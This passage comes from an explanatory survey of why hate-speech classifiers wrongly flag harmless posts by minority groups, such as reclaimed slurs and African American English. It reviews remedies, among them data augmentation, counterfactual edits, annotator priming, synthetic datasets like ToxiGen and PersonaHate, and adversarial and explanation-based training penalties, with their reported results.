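If the platform guesses instead, it creates a record of people's probable sexual orientation or gender identity. A leak, or a demand from a hostile government, could do far more damage than a wrongly deleted post. Tedeschini and Fasulo list privacy, consent, stereotyping and misclassification as concerns. They used the guesses only for training, and they state on their project page that they do not endorse the system as a way to identify anyone. Someone else could still use a network trained to predict LGBTQ affiliation to identify people.

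The guesses are also not very accurate. The Italian network agreed with DeepSeek's answers 75% of the time, and nobody checked those answers with the people who wrote the posts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people who post a slur belong to the group it names, and a platform guesses correctly for 75% of members and 75% of outsiders. It would exempt 75 members and 225 outsiders, so three quarters of the exemptions would go to outsiders.

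Even a correct guess that a writer belongs to a group would not show whether their use of a slur is abusive, since members can use the group's slurs to hurt each other. People in a broad community also differ on which words they accept. All four annotators who answered Dorn and colleagues' questions about themselves identified with "queer", but only two identified with "dyke".

The conversation is a better source of context than a guess about the author. It can show whether a slur first appeared in the post that someone is answering, and whether the person addressed took it as a joke. The platform already has the conversation and can use it without recording anyone's sexuality. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues cite work on Spanish posts about the pandemic in which such context raised macro F1 by up to 5.5 points, although that was for hate speech in general, not reclaimed slurs. Using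 the conversation raises its own privacy problems, because the software has to process other people's messages too, which members of a private group may not expect. It also can't help with the photo from the lesbian bar if nobody has replied yet.

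## Remedies that change the data or the labels

A classifier learns from its training posts and their labels, so one way to reduce false alarms is to change the posts or the labels and train it again.

### Adding harmless sentences

"I am a gay man" got a high toxicity score because too few harmless comments in the Wikipedia data contained "gay". Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. For each word, they added enough to bring the toxic share of examples with that word down to the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for different lengths of text because toxic comments tend to be short. Nobody had to label the new passages because the team assumed that published articles are harmless. They then checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were harmless.

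They trained ten networks on the original data, ten on the enlarged data and ten on data with 4,620 random passages added instead.

| | Original data | Passages with identity terms added | Random passages added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| False positive equality difference | 74.1 | 52.9 | 77.7 |
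| False negative equality difference | 36.7 | 30.7 | 36.9 |

The equality differences are presumably totals for all ten networks, since they are too large for a single network, whose sum over 51 terms can't exceed 51. If so, the false positive rate for a term differed from the overall rate by an average of about 14.5 percentage points before the change and 10.4 points after it.

Adding the encyclopedia text barely reduced accuracy, but it removed less than a third of the unevenness. One reason may be that people rarely describe themselves in an encyclopedia, so the training data still contained few harmless sentences like "I am a gay man". The method also helps only with words on a prepared list, and it suits "gay" better than "black" or "white", which have many unrelated uses.

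### Swapping gendered words

To stop their networks from treating "woman" as a sign of sexism, Park and colleagues copied the training tweets, replaced each gendered word in the copy with its opposite-gender counterpart, and trained on both versions. "She drives like an idiot" would then appear alongside "He drives like an idiot" with the same label, so the gendered word would no longer help predict the label.

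In the network that read tweets word by word, the gap in false positive rates between sentences about women and sentences about men fell from 25.4 to 4.0 percentage points, while AUC on ordinary test tweets fell only from 0.887 to 0.879. The gap shrank less in the other two kinds of network, from 26.3 to 10.4 points and from 30.6 to 9.8, with a similar drop in AUC.

The networks were still inaccurate even when their error rates were equal. On the template sentences, the first network's AUC rose only from 0.633 to 0.657, so it still often confused compliments with insults, though about equally for both genders. Training it first on Founta and colleagues' tweets, without swapping, raised that AUC to 0.761 but left a gap of 18.1 points.

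The team got its best template result from the network with attention, by combining both methods with word vectors from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes. The network's AUC on the templates rose from 0.631 to 0.912 and the gap shrank to 3.0 points, while its AUC on ordinary tweets fell from 0.890 to 0.855. Some of that drop may have come from the network no longer using the shortcut, which still works on test tweets with the same imbalance as the training tweets.

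Swapping identity words can also make the original label wrong. "Women belong in the kitchen" is a sexist cliché, but "Men belong in the kitchen" could be a joke mocking people who repeat that cliché.

### Editing a post until its label changes

*Counterfactually augmented data* consists of posts edited as little as possible to reverse their label, for example from hateful to harmless. Since the two versions differ by only a few words, a classifier trained on both should learn which words made the post hateful. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested whether training on such data reduces false alarms. They compared BERT models trained only on original posts with BERT models trained after edited posts had replaced a quarter of the originals (for sexism) or half (for hate speech).

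| Task and test posts | False positive rate, original posts | False positive rate, with edits | False negative rate, original posts | False negative rate, with edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech, posts with identity terms | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, *HateCheck* | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, *HateCheck* cases about women | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

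After the edits, macro F1 rose in all four tests, but in three of them the model also flagged more harmless posts, which macro F1 alone does not show. Part of this increase in false alarms may have occurred because the new models flag more posts of every kind. If so, a higher threshold would undo some of it. The study does not compare models at equal false negative rates, so it is unknown how much of the increase this explains.

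The kind of edit matters too. Changing "Black people are ruining this town" to "The council is ruining this town" makes the group's name the main difference between a hateful post and a harmless one, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of hate. If the editor instead writes "Black people are not ruining this town", the name appears under both labels and no longer helps predict which one applies.

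Sen and colleagues found that models trained only on edits of the first kind generally had the highest false positive rates, and that those trained on a mixture of edits did better. On posts with gendered words from the original sexism dataset, for example, the false positive rate was 21% without edits, 25% with a mixture and 29% with edits to gendered words only.

### Telling annotators the dialect

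New posts won't help much if annotators misjudge them. Sap, Card and colleagues tried to change those judgments by *priming* annotators, or telling them a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race before they rated it. They chose 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets, covering the different dialects and labels. Three separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers rated the tweets, and each tweet received five ratings from each group. The control group saw only the tweet. The second group also saw the dialect inferred by Blodgett and colleagues' model, and the third also saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect.

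Workers answered whether the tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. The team counted "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The results for AAE tweets were:

| | Control | Told the likely dialect | Told the likely race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean offensiveness "to anyone" | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Share answering "yes" for "anyone" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Mean offensiveness to the worker | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

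Both kinds of priming significantly lowered the ratings for "anyone". For the workers' own reactions, only the information about race had a significant effect.

Lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate, though. The instructions told primed workers that certain words are "usually less toxic when used by a minority", and gave the suffix "-ass" as an example. Workers may have followed this hint. They may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the team acknowledges, since about three quarters of them were White. If priming only makes annotators lenient, they will also excuse abuse written in AAE, and the people it targets will often be Black.

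On the other hand, the hint is correct for many tweets, such as "I saw his ass yesterday", which isn't an insult. A worker who doesn't know this can only label the tweet correctly by luck, and telling them biases them no more than explaining any other unfamiliar word would.

Researchers could decide between these explanations by first having AAE speakers sort the tweets into abusive and harmless ones. If priming makes workers more accurate, their ratings should fall for harmless tweets and stay high for abusive ones. Sap, Card and colleagues give only averages over all AAE tweets, which fit both explanations. They also didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so the effect on its accuracy is unknown. The experiment is good evidence that annotators' labels depend on what they know about a tweet, but it doesn't show that the new labels are better.

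The information can also be wrong, because the dialect model is a poor guide to race. Some workers were presumably told that a White author was Black. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, call background on the author a "double-edged sword" because it can help annotators recognise harmless uses of a word or bring out their prejudices. The workers' ratings in this experiment fell on average, but less well-meaning annotators could react differently.

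### Filtering, an ensemble and relabelling

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared three remedies on Founta and colleagues' tweets. They left out spam, combined the hateful and abusive tweets into one toxic class, and trained a large RoBERTa model for each remedy.

- *Data filtering* discards tweets that may teach the model shortcuts. In the most successful version, the team trained RoBERTa once, recorded how confident it was in each tweet's correct label during training, and kept the third of the tweets on which it was least confident.
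- A *bias-aware ensemble* trains RoBERTa together with a simple model that sees only the suspected shortcuts, such as the number of swear words. The simple model accounts for whatever the shortcuts can explain, which should push RoBERTa to learn from everything else. After training, the team discards the simple model.
- *Relabelling by dialect* changes the labels. GPT-3 rewrote AAE tweets in White-aligned English, and if a classifier found the new version of a toxic tweet harmless, the team relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets, or 12%.

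The last column of the next table gives the share of African American authors' tweets that each model flagged minus the share for White authors, in percentage points. The authors had stated their race in a survey.

| Training | F1 | False positive rate, identity terms | False positive rate, AAE | Gap between authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tweets | 92.3 | 10.2% | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Random third | 92.2 | 9.3% | 16.7% | 5.0 |
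| Hardest third | 92.6 | 6.3% | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Easiest third | 91.9 | 5.9% | 19.5% | 7.8 |
| Ensemble, swear words | 85.6 | 14.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ensemble, dialect | 92.3 | Not tested | 16.1% | 5.1 |
| AAE tweets relabelled | 91.6 | Not tested | 12.7% | 3.7 |

Filtering the training data to keep only the hardest third of examples lowered the false positive rate on tweets with identity terms by about four percentage points without reducing accuracy. The improvement is less certain than it looks, because the published percentages imply that only 293 harmless test tweets contained such a term and that false alarms fell from about 30 to 18.

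The swear-word ensemble reduced the false positive rate on tweets with swear words from 64.7% to 43.7%, as intended, but swear words are also real evidence of toxicity in this dataset. Overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and the problem with identity terms got worse.

Relabelling reduced dialect bias the most. It lowered the false positive rate on AAE by 4.1 points, compared with 3.1 for training on the hardest third of the data and 0.8 for the ensemble. Only relabelling clearly narrowed the gap between Black and White authors. Training on the hardest third left that gap almost unchanged, and training on a random third narrowed it slightly more. Relabelling also lowered F1 by 0.7 points, but the test labels contain the same kind of suspected mistakes that the team had corrected in the training data, so a model could lose points for classifying those posts correctly.

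Training on the easiest third of the data produced the fewest false alarms on identity terms but the most on AAE. A team that tested only identity terms might have chosen that subset and made its classifier worse for Black users.

The leniency objection also applies to relabelling. The method only changes labels from toxic to harmless, so a model trained on them is almost certain to flag less AAE. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with 84% on average, which suggests that around 150 of the 954 changes were mistakes. GPT-3 also tended to make the tweets milder. In one, "yo ass" became "you", and in another, the n-word became "guy". These translations are fair if the original words were harmless, but the same changes would also soften an insult. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a demonstration, warn against using it in practice, and recommend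 AAE speakers as annotators instead.

None of the remedies helped much with slurs and reclaimed slurs. Most of the models flagged about 86% of the harmless tweets containing them, but judging by the percentages, there were probably only 14 such tweets, too few to draw conclusions from.

### Posts written to fool the classifier

Existing posts may not include the examples that would most help train a classifier. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write new ones. The annotators entered hateful and harmless posts on a website and saw at once whether a RoBERTa model had misclassified them. After about 10,000 posts, the team retrained the model with the new data, and the annotators again tried to write posts that it would misclassify.

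Four rounds produced 41,255 posts, 54% of them hateful. From the second round on, half of the posts were minimal edits that reversed a label. In the last two rounds, annotators took ideas from real hate sites, and in the fourth they also looked for difficult harmless posts, such as neutral discussions of a group.

The first model was trained on 468,928 posts from 11 public datasets, and it misclassified 54.7% of the annotators' posts. By the fourth round the share had fallen to 27.7%, although the annotators had become better at the task. Accuracy on *HateCheck* rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the final one, which also classified 93% of the harmless cases correctly. However, the model trained after the first round classified only 67% of the harmless cases correctly, fewer than the first model did, possibly because nearly two thirds of the first round's posts were hateful.

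The *HateCheck* score may be too high. In the second round, the annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses that resembles *HateCheck*'s tests, and two of the four authors had also helped create *HateCheck*. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, though they found only 21 nearly identical sentences. Sen and colleagues took their hate speech edits from this dataset, so the overlap may also explain why their hate speech model had fewer false alarms on *HateCheck* and more elsewhere.

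The final model was less impressive on posts that other people had written. Zhang and colleagues measured its F1 at 72.4 on HateXplain, 82.3 on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and 66.7 on Measuring Hate Speech. Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained on 13 ordinary datasets, came within about two points of it on HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech, and scored 8.5 points higher on Davidson and colleagues' tweets.

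The method is also expensive. The annotators worked for four months at £16 an hour, and experts reviewed disputed posts. Because so few annotators wrote the posts, the model could learn their writing habits. Its performance dropped substantially on posts by annotators whose writing was not in the training data, so the team included such posts in every test set.

### Machine-written posts

A language model can write far more posts than a small team of people can, and in any proportion the researchers want. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, with roughly 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless ones for each, so that a group's name doesn't help a classifier predict the label. They showed GPT-3 example sentences about a group, all toxic or all harmless, and had it continue in the same style. About 98% of the results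 contain no swear words or slurs, so a classifier can't rely on those either.

For about 5% of the statements, the team also used a classifier, HateBERT, to make the text harder to classify. As GPT-3 wrote, a search program compared possible continuations by a combined score:

score = 0.5 × ln(GPT-3's probability of the next word) + 0.5 × ln(HateBERT's probability of the wrong label)

After harmless examples, the search therefore favoured harmless-sounding text that HateBERT would classify as toxic. After toxic examples, it favoured text that HateBERT would classify as harmless.

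Fine-tuning HateBERT on ToxiGen, a set of statements written by GPT-3, raised its AUC on three sets of human-written posts from 0.60 to 0.71, 0.60 to 0.67 and 0.47 to 0.66. RoBERTa gained 0.05 to 0.09 on the same sets. On ToxiGen's machine-written statements, HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.96. Much of what it learned was therefore specific to GPT-3's sentences.

Hartvigsen and colleagues built ToxiGen partly to reduce false positives on harmless mentions of a group, but they report no separate false positive rate for such mentions. Each statement is labelled toxic or harmless according to the examples used to prompt GPT-3, not the text it generated. In a sample, annotators agreed with 95% of the harmless labels but only 68% of the toxic ones, and with only 40% of the toxic ones when HateBERT had steered the generation. Many statements that annotators found harmless or ambiguous therefore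 carry a toxic label, and training on them could make a classifier flag harmless mentions, the error that balancing the dataset was meant to prevent. When Gligorić and colleagues tested classifiers on replies to hate, a HateBERT model trained on ToxiGen had the highest false positive rate.

*PersonaHate*, from November 2026, uses more varied writers and checks the labels. Zhang and colleagues had eight language models write in the voices of 2,285 invented characters. They derived more than half from hateful posts on the forum 4chan and took the rest from a general collection. Six AI judges then voted on each text, which was labeled hateful only if at least four voted that it was. On a sample of 400, the judges' labels matched the majority of three human annotators 87% of the time. The training set has 67,452 texts about 34 groups, half hateful and half harmless for each group. The team drew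 it from a full collection of 791,283 texts, which took about $120 in fees and 40 hours of computing on graphics processors to generate, not counting the judges.

The team fine-tuned existing classifiers on these texts and reports a significant improvement in average F1 over four test sets for every one of them. One of the four test sets is itself machine-written, however, and separating it from the other three changes the picture:

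| Classifier | Human-written posts, before | Human-written posts, after | Machine-written posts, before | Machine-written posts, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detoxify (BERT) | 69.6 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 86.8 |
| Vidgen and colleagues' final model | 73.8 | 73.8 | 79.4 | 87.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 77.1 | 76.3 | 82.7 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 75.9 | 78.3 | 85.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model not trained to detect hate speech, gained almost eight points on human-written posts. The classifiers already trained for this task gained little or nothing on these posts, and Cardiff-RoBERTa lost six points on Davidson and colleagues' tweets. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation and Feature Enhancement* (Nge and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the benefit of extra data depends on the combination of dataset, model and technique.

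Training a classifier on texts about many groups seems to help even with the groups on which it is weakest. A small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, had an F1 of 18.6 on machine-written texts about gay people. Training on about 2,000 texts about gay people raised it to 47.7, and training on the full set raised it to 68.0. The full set is more than 30 times as large, so size may explain much of the difference, but training on more groups also gave better results in further tests with equal amounts of data.

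F1 reflects both missed hate and false alarms. The small model at first missed most of the hateful texts, so its gain in F1 could have come entirely from catching more of them. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often any of their classifiers flag harmless texts that mention a group.

Synthetic data also depends on what the language models will write. *PersonaHate*'s generators answered between 12% and 99% of the same requests, depending on the model, so the more compliant ones supplied most of the texts. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a 2026 survey, describes similar results from earlier work, in which some models avoided whole categories of abuse. A classifier trained on such text gets few examples of the content that the generators refused to write.

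## Remedies that change how the model is trained

In ordinary training, the loss depends only on how well a classifier's scores match the labels. A developer who can't replace the posts or the labels can change the loss instead, by adding a second quantity that the training program must also keep low:

total loss = classification loss + λ × penalty

The penalty rises when the classifier does something the developer wants to prevent, such as relying on the word "gay". The weight λ (α in some papers) sets how much the penalty counts. Too small a weight changes little, while too large a weight makes the classifier keep the penalty low at the expense of detecting abuse.

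### Hiding the dialect

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, penalised a classifier for retaining information about dialect, a method known as *adversarial training*. Their system has three parts. An *encoder* reads a tweet and turns it into a list of numbers. From those numbers, a classifier predicts the abuse label, and a third network, the *adversary*, predicts whether the tweet is in AAE. The correct answers for the adversary came from Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model. Training has four steps:

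1. The training program adjusts the encoder and the classifier without any penalty. The encoder's numbers then contain whatever helps to predict the abuse labels, including signs of dialect.
2. It adjusts only the adversary, which learns to recognise AAE from the encoder's numbers.
3. It adjusts the encoder and the classifier again, with a loss that is low only if the adversary can't recognise AAE.
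4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for ten rounds, because the adversary has to relearn its task whenever the encoder changes.

The loss in step 3 is:

loss = α × L(predicted abuse label, annotators' label) + (1 − α) × L(predicted probability of AAE, 0.5)

If L is the cross-entropy loss, the second part is lowest, at 0.69, when the adversary gives a tweet a 50% probability of being in AAE, and rises to 1.20 when that probability is 90% or 10%. The team set α to 0.05, which gave hiding the dialect 19 times the weight of predicting the label. After this training, the classifier no longer flagged a harmless tweet in which the writer described being "dirty as hell bruh" and wanting a shower.

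The encoder always kept some information about dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most about ten percentage points, and abuse detection collapsed when training continued beyond six to eight passes through the data. One likely reason is that many of the words the dialect model uses to identify AAE, such as respelled swear words, also predict the abuse labels.

Even if hiding the dialect makes a classifier treat both dialects alike, it may still misread phrases such as "his ass" because it can't recognise AAE.

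### Limiting what an identity term adds

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, penalised BERT for relying on identity terms. (They are not the team behind the *Measuring Hate Speech* corpus.) Their method, *explanation regularisation*, blanks out a term and measures how much the classifier's answer changes. The measurement uses the raw score s, which is BERT's sum for "hateful" minus its sum for "not hateful". Here is an invented example:

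| Sentence | s | s with "gay" blanked out | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "My gay neighbour brought cake" | 0.4 | −1.8 | 2.2 |
| "Our gay cousin brought cake" | 0.1 | −1.7 | 1.8 |
| "Every gay teacher brought cake" | 0.6 | −1.6 | 2.2 |

The first sentence is the original post. Its raw score of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 60%, and without "gay" the probability is 14%, so the word alone gets the post flagged. The simpler version of the method, *occlusion*, uses only this row and puts the contribution of "gay" at 2.2. *Sampling and occlusion* has a language model replace the neighbouring words, as in the other two rows, and takes the average difference, here 2.0. The penalty covers every word w in the post that is on a list of identity terms:

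total loss = classification loss + α × Σ (contribution of w)²

With α at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.0² = 0.4. The classification loss for this harmless post is 0.91, so the total is 1.31. If training reduces the contribution of "gay" from 2.0 to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.025.

Plain occlusion also penalises the classifier on hateful posts such as "Gay people are disgusting", where removing the identity term should lower the score. Sampling reduces this problem because it measures what "gay" adds next to various other words, so the classifier can still react to particular combinations. Kennedy and colleagues suggest this is one reason their method detected more hate speech than deleting the terms did.

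They trained BERT on posts from Gab and, separately, from Stormfront. The list for Gab had 25 terms, chosen from the words with the highest weights in a logistic regression. To count false alarms, they ran the classifiers on *New York Times* articles that contained a listed term, 12,500 for Gab and 5,000 for Stormfront, and treated every flag as an error. This is reasonable except where an article quotes hateful language, but newspaper prose poorly represents how people write about themselves in posts.

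The penalty changed which words the Gab classifier relied on. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by their contribution to hateful scores, while "infection" and "poisoned" rose into the top 20. "Stayed" also entered the top 20, climbing 5,606 places, although it has nothing to do with hate. The classifier may therefore have replaced some of its old shortcuts with new ones.

### Spreading attention without a list

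Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, wanted a method that works even for terms nobody has thought to list. It uses BERT's attention weights, which set how much each token's new vector draws on the other tokens. If the vector for "girl" draws almost entirely on "girl" itself, the classifier may be judging the word without its context. *Entropy* measures how widely a token's attention is spread:

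H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the share of attention that goes to token j. BERT computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, so the team averages them and then applies softmax, which makes the shares more even. Suppose that in a four-token post, "girl" has a weight of 85% on itself and 5% on each other token, while "you" has 25% on each. After softmax, H is 1.31 for "girl" and 1.39 for "you", the maximum for four tokens. The training program averages H over all tokens in each layer and rewards high values:

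total loss = classification loss − α × Σ (average H in each layer)

This formula has no term for groups or false alarms. It is plausible that a classifier that takes in more context will also use it correctly, but this is not guaranteed.

Attention entropy can also help developers find problem words. In a BERT model trained in the usual way on tweets about women, the words with the narrowest attention included "girls", "stupid" and "trying". Attanasio and colleagues recommend treating such a list as a starting point for checks, because it depends on the dataset and may be incomplete.

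### A second task or a second classifier

Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, did the opposite of hiding information. They trained one network to predict both whether a comment was toxic and which of nine groups it mentioned, so that it would learn to separate the two:

loss = Σ β × [α × toxicity loss + (1 − α) × sum of the nine identity losses]

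The outer sum runs over all comments. α was 0.6, and β was 3 for harmless comments that mentioned a group and 1 for all others, so mistakes on the comments at risk of a false alarm counted three times as much. Vaidya and colleagues don't report results for the extra weight alone, so the weight may account for much of the improvement they attribute to the second task.

Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, used a tweet's likely dialect to determine whether it needed a second check. If a general BERT classifier flags a tweet and Blodgett and colleagues' model gives it at least a 60% probability of being in African American English (AAE), the tweet goes to a second BERT classifier, which can remove the flag. Tweets that the first classifier doesn't flag are never rechecked, so the second classifier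 cannot add flags. The team gave the second classifier extra training on unlabelled AAE tweets before fine-tuning it on labelled ones.

### Results

In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiments with explanation regularisation, and the table shows their results alongside the original ones. The teams used different tests and different kinds of F1, so only the two figures within a cell are comparable. FPR stands for false positive rate.

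| Method | Tested by | Training data | Group measure, without → with the method | F1, without → with the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | Xia and colleagues | Founta | FPR for "abusive" on AAE: 20.9% → 17.7% | 66.2 → 66.8 |
| Adversarial training | Xia and colleagues | Davidson (2017) | FPR for "offensive" on AAE: 38.3% → 42.6% | 75.2 → 76.1 |
| Deleting identity terms | Kennedy and colleagues | Gab | FPR on news articles: 22.2% → 10.2% | 67.9 → 63.4 |
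| Explanation regularisation, α = 0.1 | Kennedy and colleagues | Gab | FPR on news articles: 22.2% → 16.8% | 67.9 → 69.5 |
| Explanation regularisation, α = 1 | Kennedy and colleagues | Gab | FPR on news articles: 22.2% → 9.9% | 67.9 → 66.7 |
| Explanation regularisation, α = 1 | Kennedy and colleagues | Stormfront | FPR on news articles: 7.7% → 4.6% | 55.4 → 55.0 |
| Explanation regularisation, α = 0.1 | Purohit and colleagues | Gab | FPR on news articles: 29.5% → 25.4% | 60.1 → 64.2 |
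| Explanation regularisation, α = 1 | Purohit and colleagues | Stormfront | FPR on news articles: 8.1% → 9.1% | 56.5 → 56.9 |
| Explanation regularisation | Attanasio and colleagues | English misogyny tweets | BPSN AUC: 0.67 → 0.77 | 69.6 → 57.4 |
| Attention regularisation | Attanasio and colleagues | English misogyny tweets | BPSN AUC: 0.67 → 0.75 | 69.6 → 70.9 |
| Explanation regularisation | Attanasio and colleagues | MLMA, tweets about many groups | BPSN AUC: 0.67 → 0.56 | 64.7 → 76.5 |
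| Attention regularisation | Attanasio and colleagues | MLMA, tweets about many groups | BPSN AUC: 0.67 → 0.71 | 64.7 → 83.1 |
| Multi-task learning | Vaidya and colleagues | Civil Comments | Mean subgroup AUC: 0.932 → 0.941 | 66 → 71 |
| Ensemble with AAE classifier | Halevy and colleagues | Founta | FPR on AAE: 22.9% → 18.3% | 89.6 → 89.6 |
| Ensemble with AAE classifier | Halevy and colleagues | Davidson (2017) | FPR on AAE: 30.8% → 26.2% | 97.9 → 97.8 |

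Explanation regularisation on Gab with the stronger penalty reduced false alarms the most. It worked about as well as deleting the terms and lowered F1 less.

On the English misogyny tweets, explanation regularisation and attention regularisation ranked harmless sentences with identity terms below hateful ones about equally well, measured by BPSN AUC. But explanation regularisation lowered F1 on ordinary tweets by 12 points, and its results varied much more between training runs.

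The MLMA result for attention regularisation is less impressive than it looks. Because 88% of the test tweets are labelled hateful, a program that flagged every tweet would also have an F1 of about 83. The classifier was also tested on template sentences, half of them harmless. The published F1 scores imply that it flagged roughly nine in ten of the harmless ones, compared with about a quarter for ordinary BERT. These are rough estimates from averages over several runs. The AUC improved, meaning that the classifier ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones more often, but it apparently gave both kinds higher scores, so a site would have to set a new threshold to benefit.

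The ensemble's gains were measured on very few harmless AAE tweets, about 17 in the test sets from the Founta data and 13 in those from the Davidson data. Averaged over ten runs, each improvement amounts to less than one tweet per run. With the Founta data, the ensemble still flagged AAE tweets 3.2 times as often as other tweets.

### Incomplete lists and missed abuse

A method that depends on a list can fail if the list is missing a word. When Attanasio and colleagues removed "woman" and "women" from the list for explanation regularisation and retrained on the English misogyny tweets, BPSN AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.67, about the same as without any remedy, and F1 on ordinary tweets fell from 57 to 51. The original list for Gab has no word for disabled people or immigrants, two of the seven groups in *HateCheck*. Multi-task learning has the same weakness because it needs labels for each group.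 Vaidya and colleagues acknowledge that their network can't adapt when new identities appear.

Translating a list of English terms isn't enough for another language either. When Attanasio and colleagues did this with Google Translate for Italian misogyny tweets, BPSN AUC fell from 0.48 to 0.46. Attention regularisation, which needs no translation, reached 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 expected from random scores.

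Ignoring identity terms can leave more abuse undetected. If the software deletes "Muslims" from "Muslims should be deported", the classifier receives only "should be deported". On Gab, deleting the 25 terms raised the share of hateful posts that BERT missed from 33% to 40%, while explanation regularisation lowered it slightly, to 31%. But on Stormfront, BERT missed slightly fewer hateful posts after the terms were deleted.

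The ensemble is meant to reduce false alarms on Black users' tweets, but dialect errors can also make it miss abuse. Halevy and colleagues examined all 17 AAE tweets that the ensemble misclassified in one run. Two were racist attacks on Black people that the general classifier had correctly flagged. The dialect model had mistaken them for AAE, so the second classifier removed the flags.

### Other datasets

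Purohit and colleagues confirmed that explanation regularisation reduces false alarms on Gab, but found no benefit on Stormfront. When Halevy and colleagues applied the method to AAE, the false positive rate fell from 30.8% to 24.6% on the Davidson data but rose slightly, from 30.0% to 31.9%, on four datasets combined. They also tested MinDiff, which penalises differences between the scores given to AAE tweets and other tweets. On the Founta data, F1 fell from 90 to 43 on average, apparently because about half of the training runs produced a useless classifier that treated both dialects equally by flagging almost nothing.

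In their survey, Garg and colleagues also retested the bias-aware ensemble that Zhou and colleagues had tested on the Founta data. On that dataset, the ensemble lowered the false positive rate on AAE from 11.5% to 7.5%. On the two smaller Twitter datasets, the rate stayed at 2.4% on one and rose from 0.9% to 30.8% on the other. Garg and colleagues suspect that these datasets were too small and had other biases.

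### Labels that no penalty can correct

Adversarial training raised the false positive rate on the Davidson data. Xia and colleagues suggest that the test was too small to be representative, because annotators had labelled 97% of its AAE tweets as toxic, leaving only 49 on which to measure false positives. But the small test can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier also flagged slightly more tweets as offensive in a separate set of 20,000 AAE tweets (24.3%, up from 23.7%). The training data probably had the same shortage of harmless AAE tweets.

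The classification loss still trains the classifier to reproduce the annotators' mistakes. A penalty can work against this, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Garg and colleagues conclude that changing the model alone can't directly remove annotators' bias.

Wrong labels also make it harder to tell whether a remedy works. Halevy and colleagues judged that annotators had mislabelled 6 of the 17 tweets in their error analysis. If they are right, the ensemble classified those six correctly. But the sample is small, and they were judging an ensemble they had developed themselves.

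### Work since 2025

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing remedies on BERT with Civil Comments, including attention regularisation and several changes to the training data. None narrowed every gap in errors between racial, gender and religious groups. Attention regularisation, for example, reduced the gap in missed abuse between comments about women and men from 12.0 to 7.1 percentage points, but widened the gap between comments about Black and White people from 10.0 to 11.7.

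The team then penalised the contribution of identity terms, as in explanation regularisation, but measured that contribution in several ways. These penalties consistently narrowed the gaps in missed abuse, usually with little loss of accuracy. The evidence on false alarms is weaker, because BERT's gaps in false positive rates for race and gender were at most half a percentage point to begin with, and the comparison didn't include sexual orientation. Wang and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty separately for each fairness measure, so a single classifier might not achieve all the reported improvements.

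They also found that when the penalty used attention weights, those weights became much less useful for finding biased predictions, though blanking out words still worked. A developer should therefore test the classifier with a different measure from the one used in training. Swapping identity terms and comparing the scores was more reliable than any of the explanation methods for choosing the fairest of several classifiers.

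Two papers from 2026 combine or extend these ideas. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) adds two terms to the classification loss, an adversarial one with a weight of 0.5 and one with a weight of 0.2 for departing from the words that people highlighted as reasons for a label. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) also compares the classifier's reliance on each word with people's highlights:

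penalty = Σ (share of highlighting on a word) × ln(share of highlighting / share of the classifier's reliance)

If people give "gay" and "disgusting" equal importance but 90% of the classifier's reliance is on "gay", the penalty is 0.51. If the shares match, it is 0. The training program applies this penalty only to posts labelled as harmful, so any reduction in false alarms on harmless posts containing "gay" has to come from what the classifier learns on harmful ones.

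## Large language models as classifiers

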